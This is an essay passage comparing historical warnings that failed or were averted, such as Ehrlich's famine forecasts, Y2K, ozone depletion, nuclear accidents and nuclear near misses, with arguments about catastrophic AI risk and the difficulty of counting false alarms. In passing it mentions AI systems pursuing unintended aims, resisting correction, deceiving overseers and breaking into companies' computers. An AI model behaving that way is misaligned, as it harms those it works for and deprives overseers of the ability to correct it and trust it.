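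McKenzie also compared Ehrlich's claim that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history were already alive with Yudkowsky's claim that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of those children would start kindergarten around 2028. McKenzie called both men fatalists who would never admit a mistake, and saw a grim similarity between Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres and forced sterilisation.

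Matching quotations is a weak method, because people who expect mass death tend to sound alike whether or not they are right. Churchill's 1924 essay would match Yudkowsky's article just as well, and the bomb Churchill imagined was built 21 years later.

McKenzie's arguments about the technology are better. Yudkowsky often compares a fight against a superintelligence to a child's chess game against a strong computer. McKenzie objects that chess has fixed rules and that a computer can practise it by playing itself millions of times, but can't practise that way in the real world. He adds that Yudkowsky assumes extra intelligence never brings diminishing returns.

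A reader replied below the article that engineers mastered chess decades ago because it is simple, which doesn't show that the harder task is impossible. AI systems have since broken into real companies' computers, a task very unlike a board game. The reader also pointed out that the human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a machine doesn't. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence peaks at the human level, but the reader mostly assumed that a greater intelligence could defeat everyone on Earth.

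Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and columnists reviewed his record. Reason called him "a reverse Cassandra" because so many people believed his false prophecies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Ehrlich's Life Is Over* pointed out that he had trained as an entomologist, not a demographer. The Breakthrough Institute recalled that in 2023 he had insisted he had made some mistakes "but no basic ones". Nater (2026) defended him as a highly respected scientist in *The response to Paul Ehrlich’s death*, written on behalf of Population Connection, a group Ehrlich helped to found. In December, Demsas attacked a scientific journal's tribute for giving Ehrlich's most influential book a single paragraph, but credited him with making predictions specific enough to check.

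Reason and the Breakthrough Institute cited his failed forecast to argue against today's environmental warnings and didn't mention AI. Issues & Insights applied it to AI in September.

### How far the comparison holds

| Feature | Ehrlich's warning | The AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert standing | A distinguished biologist writing outside his field | Yudkowsky is self-taught, but Hinton and Hubinger work on AI |
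| Dated forecasts | Mass famine in the 1970s | Yudkowsky's depends on when someone builds a superintelligence; others name years |
| Drastic remedies | Compulsory sterilisation | A worldwide halt, with airstrikes if necessary |
| Mechanism | Population outgrows the food supply | Machines pursue unintended aims and resist correction |
| Room for correction | Many harvests, and survivors to plant again | Possibly none after the first great failure |

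Risk-concerned writers can fairly say that Hinton knows far more about neural networks than Ehrlich knew about farming, but this helps their case less than it seems to, because knowing how an AI system works doesn't tell anyone how the world will respond to it. Even an expert on wheat in 1968 would have needed to know how traders, governments and parents were going to behave to predict whether there would be mass starvation.

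A forecast about an unbuilt machine can't fail until someone builds it, which makes one of McKenzie's questions hard to avoid. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that their reason for predicting its end was wrong. Yudkowsky could answer by naming a result that would reassure him, such as several generations of increasingly capable systems that never deceive their overseers. If he thinks a deceptive system would pass every test, he should say what other evidence would change his mind.

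Both remedies involve governments using force on people who haven't agreed to it, but people can propose a cruel remedy for a real danger. A government can lift a ban on training AI more easily than a surgeon can reverse a sterilisation, though it couldn't undo a war that began with an airstrike. Many people who worry about AI ask for much less than Yudkowsky does.

The two mechanisms are much less alike. Hunger gave farmers a reason to grow more food, whereas competition gives AI companies a reason to hurry. Customers will punish a company for visible misbehavior by its system, but not for a flaw that appears only once the system is too powerful to correct. Ehrlich's opponents also turned out to be right because they expected technology to advance quickly. Anyone who applies that lesson to AI should expect it to keep improving, which is the first premise of the argument for catastrophic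 risk.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how people might respond to the danger from AI, so the criticism that Ehrlich left out the human response doesn't apply to them. They describe an "alignment survival story" in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people succeed in giving it human values. They doubt that this will happen, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with people's. They may be wrong, but larger wheat harvests are not evidence that people will succeed in giving AI human values.

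Some predictions of AI doom do share Ehrlich's overconfidence. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a rise in the death rate, and Yudkowsky wrote that he basically saw no hopeful outcomes. Ehrlich was wrong even though he was making predictions about farmers and families, whom people had studied for centuries. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so near-certainty about what one would do is even harder to justify. This is a strong objection to forecasters who think doom is almost inevitable, but a much weaker one to those who put the risk at 10%.

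## Y2K and the problem of counting false alarms

Ehrlich's forecast is easy to judge because he said that no emergency programme could prevent mass starvation, and the starvation never came. Most people who warn of a danger are asking others to prevent it. If others take precautions and nothing happens, the warning may have been mistaken, or the precautions may have prevented the harm.

When people act on a warning and the harm does not occur, either their actions averted it or the warning was a false alarm, meaning the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Telling these apart requires knowing what would have happened if people had ignored the warning, which nobody can observe once people have acted.

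Not every warning fits one of these definitions. The harm may come late. Someone who expected a financial crash in 2005 would have seemed wrong until 2008. The harm may also be real but smaller than people feared. Around 1980, some people saw acid rain as a rapidly growing disaster. According to Science Feedback's *Scientists didn’t announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s*, a ten-year American research programme found damage to certain lakes, streams and mountain spruce forests, while other studies found little effect on crops. Governments also cut the pollution responsible, so some of the feared harm may have been averted. Other cases are still undecided, because studies conflict or because a chemical could take thirty years to cause cancer.

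A quiet outcome alone does little to show whether a danger was real. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that precautions would prevent harm from a real one 90% of the time. If people take the precautions and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was imaginary rises only from 50% to about 53%, because that outcome was certain if the danger was imaginary and 90% likely if it was real. If nobody had taken precautions, and a real danger was certain to do harm without them, the same outcome would have raised the chance to 100%. The best evidence about a warning therefore comes from places where people did little about it.

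### The two-digit year

Y2K, short for "year 2000", was a fault in how computers stored dates. When memory was expensive, programmers saved space by recording only the last two digits of a year, so 1998 became 98. Many assumed their programs would be replaced before the century ended. In those still running, 2000 would become 00, which a computer could read as 1900. A pension system calculating the age of someone born in 1930 would subtract 30 from 00 and get minus 30.

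*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how people extended a plausible worry about old mainframe computers to electronic devices of all kinds. In 1998 the UK House of Commons Library listed lifts, safes, fax machines and vending machines among the equipment at risk. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%. Others expected failures to spread between systems and cause "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase common enough to have its own abbreviation. John Koskinen, who ran the US government's effort, said in January 2000 that this would have happened if work on the problem had stopped in early 1998. Most people who used the phrase meant the collapse of modern society, not human extinction.

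Estimates of what the world spent on Y2K repairs vary widely. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost at about US$300 billion, and Quiggin says it may have been as much as US$500 billion. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (March 2000) put it at nearly £400 billion, or about US$630 billion at the time. The world's output in 2000 was roughly US$34 trillion, so the repairs cost about 1% to 2% of a year's output, spread over several years.

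Very little went wrong on 1 January. Quiggin found nothing worse in Australia and New Zealand than a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. A US spy satellite was out of action for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*. One of the more serious failures went unnoticed until May. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

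### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted. He had said much the same before the outcome was known, in a September 1999 article in the Australian Financial Review headed "Y2K bug may never bite". He wanted organisations to repair the few systems that had to run without interruption, and to fix the rest if they failed.

His best evidence is Italy. The Italian government's Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian organisations worked only on critical systems, and most foreign experts thought even that work was inadequate. A British body advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did South Korea or Russia, which had also done little.

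Quiggin also uses small businesses as a comparison. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and surveys suggested that many were not ready. Few reported trouble afterwards. In its final report, the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion explained that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. In surveys, over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches before the date arrived, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin replies that this shows small firms were successfully fixing faults as they appeared, which is what he had recommended.

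He also had a reason to doubt the most frightening prediction, that chips in lifts and power stations would fail all at once. Such a chip would lose its date setting whenever it lost power, for instance during a battery change, so a device that couldn't work without the correct date would have broken down long before 2000.

Another of Quiggin's arguments is weaker. Many organisations' computers had started handling the 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999. No critical system failed, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. But large organisations had already repaired many of their systems. And a run of no failures doesn't justify an estimate of exactly zero, for the same reason that Laplace's rule never gives one.

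In defence of the repairs, The CFO argued that poorer countries escaped because they relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. The head of New Zealand's Y2K Readiness Commission said the same about Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, according to Chris Barton in The New Zealand Herald. Quiggin accepts that this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, since the fault was most common in old programs.

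The other explanation is that Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin compared this in *Y2K* to herd immunity, in which vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated. Businesses in many countries used the same operating systems and commercial software, so a supplier that corrected its product for American customers also corrected it for Italian ones.

Quiggin answers that the official advice was to check vast numbers of individual devices, and nobody in America could have checked a lift in Italy. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and save the money. The first point is good. The second works for a single small country, but if every country had waited for others to make the repairs, far fewer would have been made. Italy is therefore strong evidence that most of the device checking was unnecessary, but much weaker evidence that the software repairs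 suppliers made for everyone were unnecessary too.

Engineers who had done the work replied below his article. One had worked on computer systems for medical laboratories and said his team found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. The samples were perishable and some tests were urgent, so staff could not simply have caught up after a breakdown. Another thought Australia's welfare system would probably have failed to pay large numbers of people for hours or days. A third remembered filling in a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that didn't use the date.

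The people recalling this work have a reason to think it mattered, but their accounts are specific and believable. Quiggin agreed that the repairs had succeeded in big organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates. He himself sat on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where the official guidance included checking the microwave ovens.

People still dispute how much of the money went on systems that needed fixing, such as those in medical laboratories, and how much on ones that didn't, such as microwave ovens. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated in 2000 that the world had overspent by US$70 billion. That is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of the total, whereas Quiggin thinks most of the spending was wasted. Neither estimate is based on a careful audit, because nobody carried one out. Australia's official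 report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, interviewed for WNYC Studios' *The Last Worst Time*, thought that the work had prevented real problems, but that nobody had gone back to check whether the money was well spent.

Y2K was several different warnings. The warning that lifts and ovens would stop was a false alarm, because they kept working even where nobody had checked them. So was the warning of a general collapse, which depended on such devices failing together. But the warning about laboratories, pensions and payrolls was at least partly about a real harm that repairs averted. Strom counts Y2K as a panic, Pitcher credits the repairs, and each is partly right. Counting Y2K as a single failed prediction leaves out the warning that came closest to being true.

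The Sheffield case also shows a limit to waiting for things to break before fixing them. That policy works when people notice a fault quickly and can still correct it. The hospital's computer produced results that looked normal for five months, and by the time a member of staff became suspicious, women had already made decisions based on them.

### Noonan's opposite lesson

Peggy Noonan's late 2023 Wall Street Journal column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, used the same event to argue for alarm. She passed on an acquaintance's theory that the twenty-first century has been "a reverse Y2K". On this theory, the havoc people had prepared for at midnight came later, through algorithms that divided people and products that addicted children. Few people took precautions then, because 2000 had turned out all right. Noonan fears that people are now accepting AI just as passively.

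Her closing line is "We have to focus as if this is Y2K, only real." Earlier in the column, though, she wrote that remedies "may have saved the day". If they did, the Y2K threat was real too, and it is a better precedent for her than she allows, because people heeded a warning and prevented the harm. Otherwise, Y2K gives her readers no reason to believe the next warning.

Her reasons for fearing AI do not depend on Y2K. She cites Henry Kissinger's question about what happens if people cannot contain the technology, Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI might try to take over or eliminate human civilisation, and her own distrust of the people in Silicon Valley. She is right that people may prepare less next time if they treat a quiet outcome as proof that there was no danger. But she offers no evidence that memories of Y2K made anyone careless about social media, and most of its early users probably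 never connected the two.

### The ozone layer

A clearer example of averted harm is the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to this layer. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

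In the early 1980s, scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning over Antarctica every spring. The thinning worsened rapidly until the early 1990s, when up to 60% of the ozone in the affected area was disappearing. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phased out production of CFCs and similar gases. Science Feedback reports that the yearly ozone holes roughly stabilised early this century. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

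The world has only one atmosphere, so researchers had no equivalent of Italy to compare it with and instead modeled what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA estimated that 17% of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The United Nations Environment Programme has estimated that acting on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

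The 67% figure depends on the assumption that CFC production would have kept growing every year for decades. Governments would surely have acted eventually as the damage became obvious, so the treaty may have prevented less damage than the model predicts. But the chemistry behind the estimate is sound. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that levels of a chlorine compound rose sharply where ozone fell. Nobody tested the predictions of a Y2K collapse nearly as well.

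Some of the harm from ozone depletion occurred early, which made the predictions of further harm much easier to believe. People could see the ozone hole growing while there was still time to stop it.

### How the lists are made

Ozone nevertheless appears in "50 years of failed eco-pocalyptic predictions", a well-known list that Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled in 2019 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The Washington Times (2019) reprinted favourites from the list, including a 1974 headline, "Great peril to Life: Gas pares away Earth's ozone". Anyone who concludes that there was never a great peril because they see none today is mistaking an averted harm for a false alarm.

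The full list has 30 entries, according to *Goose eggs no climate doomsday warning has come true*. The Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* reports that the list's compilers were looking for notably wild predictions by notable people. A search like that can't find a sober prediction that came true, and it tends to find the same people repeatedly. At least two of the six favourites in The Washington Times are Ehrlich's, including a forecast that everyone would disappear "in a cloud of blue steam by 1989".

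Two more of the six are headlines about a coming ice age. Science Feedback points out that a review of climate research published from 1965 to 1979 found only a few studies that predicted cooling, while most of the literature emphasised warming. The best-known cooling study calculated what would happen if fine particles in the air increased greatly, which they didn't, partly because governments limited the pollution.

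Lists of false alarms often leave out the conditions attached to the original predictions. The Heritage Foundation's *Warming Up to the Cold Facts About Climate* quotes the Harvard biologist George Wald, who said in 1970 that civilisation would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken". The article then treats civilisation's survival as proof that he was wrong. But survival proves this only if government action in the 1970s didn't save civilisation. Wald probably was wrong, because that action seems far too modest to have done so.

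Many of the other entries are predictions that simply failed. Washington Policy Center's *Earth Day 2022* (2022) includes a forecast that at least three-quarters of all animal species would be extinct by 1995. The lists are good evidence that eminent people sometimes make absurd predictions, but like the coffee story, they can't show how often this happens.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is a collection with the opposite bias. The agency asked specialists to find out when people first warned of a hazard, how others used the information, and what the costs and benefits were. All 14 case studies are about warnings that people ignored or acted on too late. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

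The editors knew they had only one kind of case. They had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases of ignored warnings about leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco, and a chapter on false alarms.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

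That chapter grew out of the most careful attempt to check such claims. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from four sources critical of such alarms, including one by Milloy.

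A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated something because officials suspected a risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists all 88 verdicts.

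| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The swine flu case shows how researchers can identify a false alarm with some confidence. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of the country's 200 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of reports that the vaccine was causing a rare nerve disease. The flu did not return anywhere in the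 world that winter. The vaccine can't have been the reason, since most Americans had not received it.

Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. A false alarm can still have deserved a response. But the response could have been more limited. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic.

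The other three genuine cases are the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food, and a maize disease. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a process that doesn't seem to apply to people. The maize disease destroyed much of the American crop in 1970, so the US government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case it was as destructive again. The disease came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. That is closer to good luck than to a mistaken fear, since nobody could have predicted the weather.

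The count of four out of 88 depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined, so it is weaker evidence against the critics than it sounds. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that scare isn't one of the four because no government restricted the vaccine. It is a false alarm by the definition used in this report, and a harmful one, since frightened parents stopped vaccinating their children.

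The researchers also require strong evidence of safety before they call an alarm false, so cases with conflicting evidence usually count as undecided. In some of these cases, the evidence may be shifting towards a false alarm. For example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated ones proved baseless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half of the list.

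Some of the risks classified as "real" are also disputed. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of testing the critics' claims but objected that the team had called highly uncertain risks real. Cox argued that they sometimes treated a statistical link between a substance and a disease as proof of causation, for example, or treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Cox thought this could explain why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that there are few genuine false alarms.

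The review shows that published lists of false alarms are unreliable. Ozone loss, asbestos in schools and second-hand smoke all appear among the 88, and all three are dangerous. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that people ignored, and their method can't support that. They counted only alarms that led to regulation and that a critic later complained about, but most baseless fears probably fade before any official acts on them. The agency's editors had also picked the ignored dangers by hand.

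To count false alarms fairly, a researcher would have to choose the warnings without knowing how they turned out. For example, they could take every warning of a new hazard that a few newspapers and medical journals published in one randomly chosen year, and follow each one for several decades. When no disaster followed a warning, they would also have to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted. The argument over Y2K suggests that this is hard even for an event that millions of people worked on.

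Even a fair count would not give a base rate for extinction, because most of the 88 cases concern chemicals, foods and medicines, which can sicken some of the people exposed to them. The count could supply the earlier model's rate of false alarms, but not the model's starting assumption about how many technologies could cause a catastrophe.

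## Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the evidence of survival

Of the technologies usually listed as past panics, only nuclear technology could have killed a large part of humanity, and only as a weapon. Columnists often treat reactors and bombs as a single example. In a Wall Street Journal column carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the writer argues that AI will have to prove itself in minor uses first, just as a switch must work millions of times before anyone installs it in a nuclear power plant. A few lines later, he adds that humanity has so far survived the atom bomb. Researchers can compare the deaths from reactor accidents with the forecasts, but they can't make that comparison for a nuclear war that hasn't happened.

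### Three reactor accidents

In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Twelve days earlier, *The China Syndrome* had opened in cinemas. In the film, a character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, the Three Mile Island accident killed nobody directly, and later studies found no clear link to long-term illness.

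The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. It killed two workers in April 1986, and 28 more workers and firemen died of radiation sickness within weeks. Some experts expected tens or hundreds of thousands of eventual deaths, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine* (2005). openDemocracy mentions a Greenpeace report that put the toll as high as 90,000, and a book that claimed millions. But WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a joint release by United Nations agencies, estimated up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Soviet scientists had made a similar estimate in 1986.

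These figures are all projections. About a quarter of those 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway, so 4,000 extra deaths would raise the number of cancer deaths by less than 3%, which is too little to detect easily. Researchers therefore estimate each person's dose and multiply it by an assumed risk. Many assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. On that assumption, a dose that gave each of 100 million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer would kill 10,000 of them, though nobody could identify which cancer deaths the radiation had caused.

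Greenpeace's *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* defends this as the most widely accepted method and denies that the high estimates were exaggerated. WHO later gave a figure of up to 9,000 that included less contaminated areas. Our World in Data is more sceptical, partly because a study found that cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher near the plant. Our World in Data now estimates 300 to 500 deaths. In 2017 it put the toll in the tens of thousands, as Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* reported that year.

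In March 2011, a tsunami disabled a nuclear plant at Fukushima in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one later death, from lung cancer, to radiation. It attributes 2,313 deaths to the stress and disruption of evacuation, although the earthquake and tsunami make these hard to separate from other deaths. Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites a study that found that 61 very old people in critical health died during the hasty evacuation itself.

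| Accident | Forecasts of eventual radiation deaths | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Few or none, according to a presidential commission | None confirmed |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 4,000 to 90,000, and in one book millions | Fewer than 100 confirmed |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 15 to 1,300, in a 2012 Stanford study | 1 from radiation, 2,313 from evacuation |

The most alarming forecasts were almost certainly far too high, but some specialists made modest ones from the start.

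### Coal and the cost of fear

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal kills about 24.6 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power kills about 0.03. The nuclear figure is the combined deaths from Chernobyl (433) and Fukushima (2,314) divided by the world's nuclear electricity generation from 1965 to 2021. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls, and the world average may be four to nine times higher.

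Coal is deadlier than nuclear power whichever estimate of Chernobyl's death toll is used. Using Greenpeace's figure of 90,000 deaths instead of 433 raises the nuclear death rate to about 0.95, and the rate for coal is still about 26 times as high.

Exaggerated fear of nuclear power therefore causes deaths wherever it keeps coal plants running. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If coal replaced it, about 200 more people would die each year at these rates. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Three economists later estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Countries stopped building reactors partly out of fear, but also because reactors became very expensive.

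The fear harmed people near Chernobyl as well. WHO called the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem. Authorities moved about 350,000 people out of the affected areas, and the later relocations did little to reduce radiation exposure.

This is good evidence for the columnists' claim that an exaggerated alarm can do more harm than the thing people fear. It is weaker evidence that the danger was imaginary, because engineers had worked hard to contain it. At Three Mile Island, a steel and concrete containment building held in most of the radioactive material even though the core had partly melted. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building, and its nuclear reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam.

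Soviet officials took at least three days to admit the accident, while children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. Our World in Data attributes about 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer to the radiation and suggests a faster response could have prevented them.

Safety measures prevented some of the harm people feared from nuclear power, but they can't explain all of its safety record. The Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design and a secretive government ran it, yet the accident killed far fewer people than the famous forecasts implied. The fact that some rules saved lives also doesn't justify every later rule. American engineers were already putting containment buildings around reactors in the 1950s, well before the mass protests against nuclear power.

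A single disaster can also ruin a good safety record. Hydropower has caused about 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, nearly all of them from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975. Without that disaster, the rate would be 0.04, about the same as for nuclear power.

### The world wars that never came

In an essay of 18 September 2026, the political scientist John Mueller takes his examples from war. He recalls a British leader's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H.G. Wells wrote that the end of everything people call life was close and unavoidable. The American diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that nothing could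 prevent it.

These forecasts failed in different ways. Palladium identifies the British leader as Stanley Baldwin, who was warning about bombers. The next war came, and bombers destroyed London's docks, Dresden and much of Tokyo. The war killed about 7% of Europe's people. Baldwin was right about the weapon but wrong about the end of civilisation, whereas the war that Grew and Morgenthau predicted did not happen.

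Mueller thinks the international system proved quite stable. The Cold War ended with "scarcely a shot being fired". He also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is hopeful, but the restraint depends on people making that decision.

He also complains that people who warn about AI are cagier than Morgenthau. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, they can claim to have been 90% right. He has a point, because survival would favour a forecast of 0% over one of 10% by only 10 to 9, but that also means it would do very little to vindicate the 0% forecast. Morgenthau has no such defence, because if "ineluctably" meant a 95% chance of war, the peace favours a 0% forecast over his by 20 to 1.

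### How near the near misses were

Mueller doesn't discuss the occasions when a nuclear war might have started by mistake. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow and, unknown to the Americans, carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm him down, and the submarine surfaced.

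Orlov's account became widely known only forty years later, and other veterans of the submarine group doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Even a nuclear attack on one destroyer might not have led to all-out war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the crisis would end in war at between 1 in 3 and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected none. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

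Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, although people sometimes say that he saved the world. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and persuade the country's leaders to act. Russian officials have since said that a launch would have required confirmation from other systems. But the leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

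Historians disagree about how dangerous Able Archer 83 was, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. A secret American review concluded in 1990 that relations with the Soviet Union might have been on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack.

The yearly risk of war depends heavily on how close these incidents came to causing one. If there were two such incidents in 80 years, and each had a one in three chance of causing a war, they added an average of about 0.8% a year to the risk. With a 1 in 100 chance each, they added only 0.025%. A sceptic can fairly say that the safeguards held each time, but in both accounts the safeguards included a particular officer's judgement.

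### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To see how much this shows about the risk, suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and independent of other years. If the chance is 1%, the chance of avoiding war for 80 years is 0.99^80, or about 45%. If there is no risk, it is 100%. Eighty years without nuclear war is therefore about 2.2 times as likely under zero risk as under a 1% yearly risk.

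| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | How far those years favour zero risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 45% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 3% | 9% | 11 to 1 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 60 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.02% | 4,600 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of zero and 1% were equally likely should now put the chance of zero at 69%, a modest increase from 50%. That leaves a 31% chance that the annual risk is 1%, which would make a war within the next 80 years more likely than not. For comparison, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 82 chance of war next year.

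The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain, but very weak evidence against the view that it was unlikely in any given year. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT. If AI had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe in each of those years, the chance of getting through all four would have been 66%, so survival is only about 1.5 times as likely with zero risk as with a 10% annual risk.

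### Records that nobody could keep

Some writers think survival is weaker evidence of safety than even these figures imply. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. This distortion, called observation selection, arises because only survivors can examine the past. The LessWrong forum post *we live in the luckiest timeline* applies it to the Cold War and concludes that people can learn "basically zero" about extinction risks from having survived them.

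The best-known version of the idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would survive it. The chance that people who are alive today will find such a catastrophe in their past is

*P* × *Q* ÷ (1 − *P* + *P* × *Q*)

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption that only one in ten populations survives, about 500 would have no eruption. Of the 500 that did, 50 would still have people afterwards. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, would then have an eruption in their past. People who took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

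The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors therefore put no confidence in historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone. They look for evidence from outside the Earth's past, such as telescope surveys of asteroids. They also criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators must be safe because the Earth has survived natural collisions at higher energies for billions of years. If such a collision could destroy a planet, only planets that had happened to survive would have observers to make the argument.

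Their paper is mainly about natural hazards, and they say deep history generally reveals little about man-made ones. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a later paper on global warming, includes nuclear war among the dangers that people may have underestimated for this reason.

#### Thomas's objection

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that observation selection is essentially irrelevant to estimating these risks. He says people should judge a risk by the evidence they have, regardless of whether they could have had different evidence. A species' long survival is evidence that the danger it faced was not great, because a great danger would probably have wiped it out.

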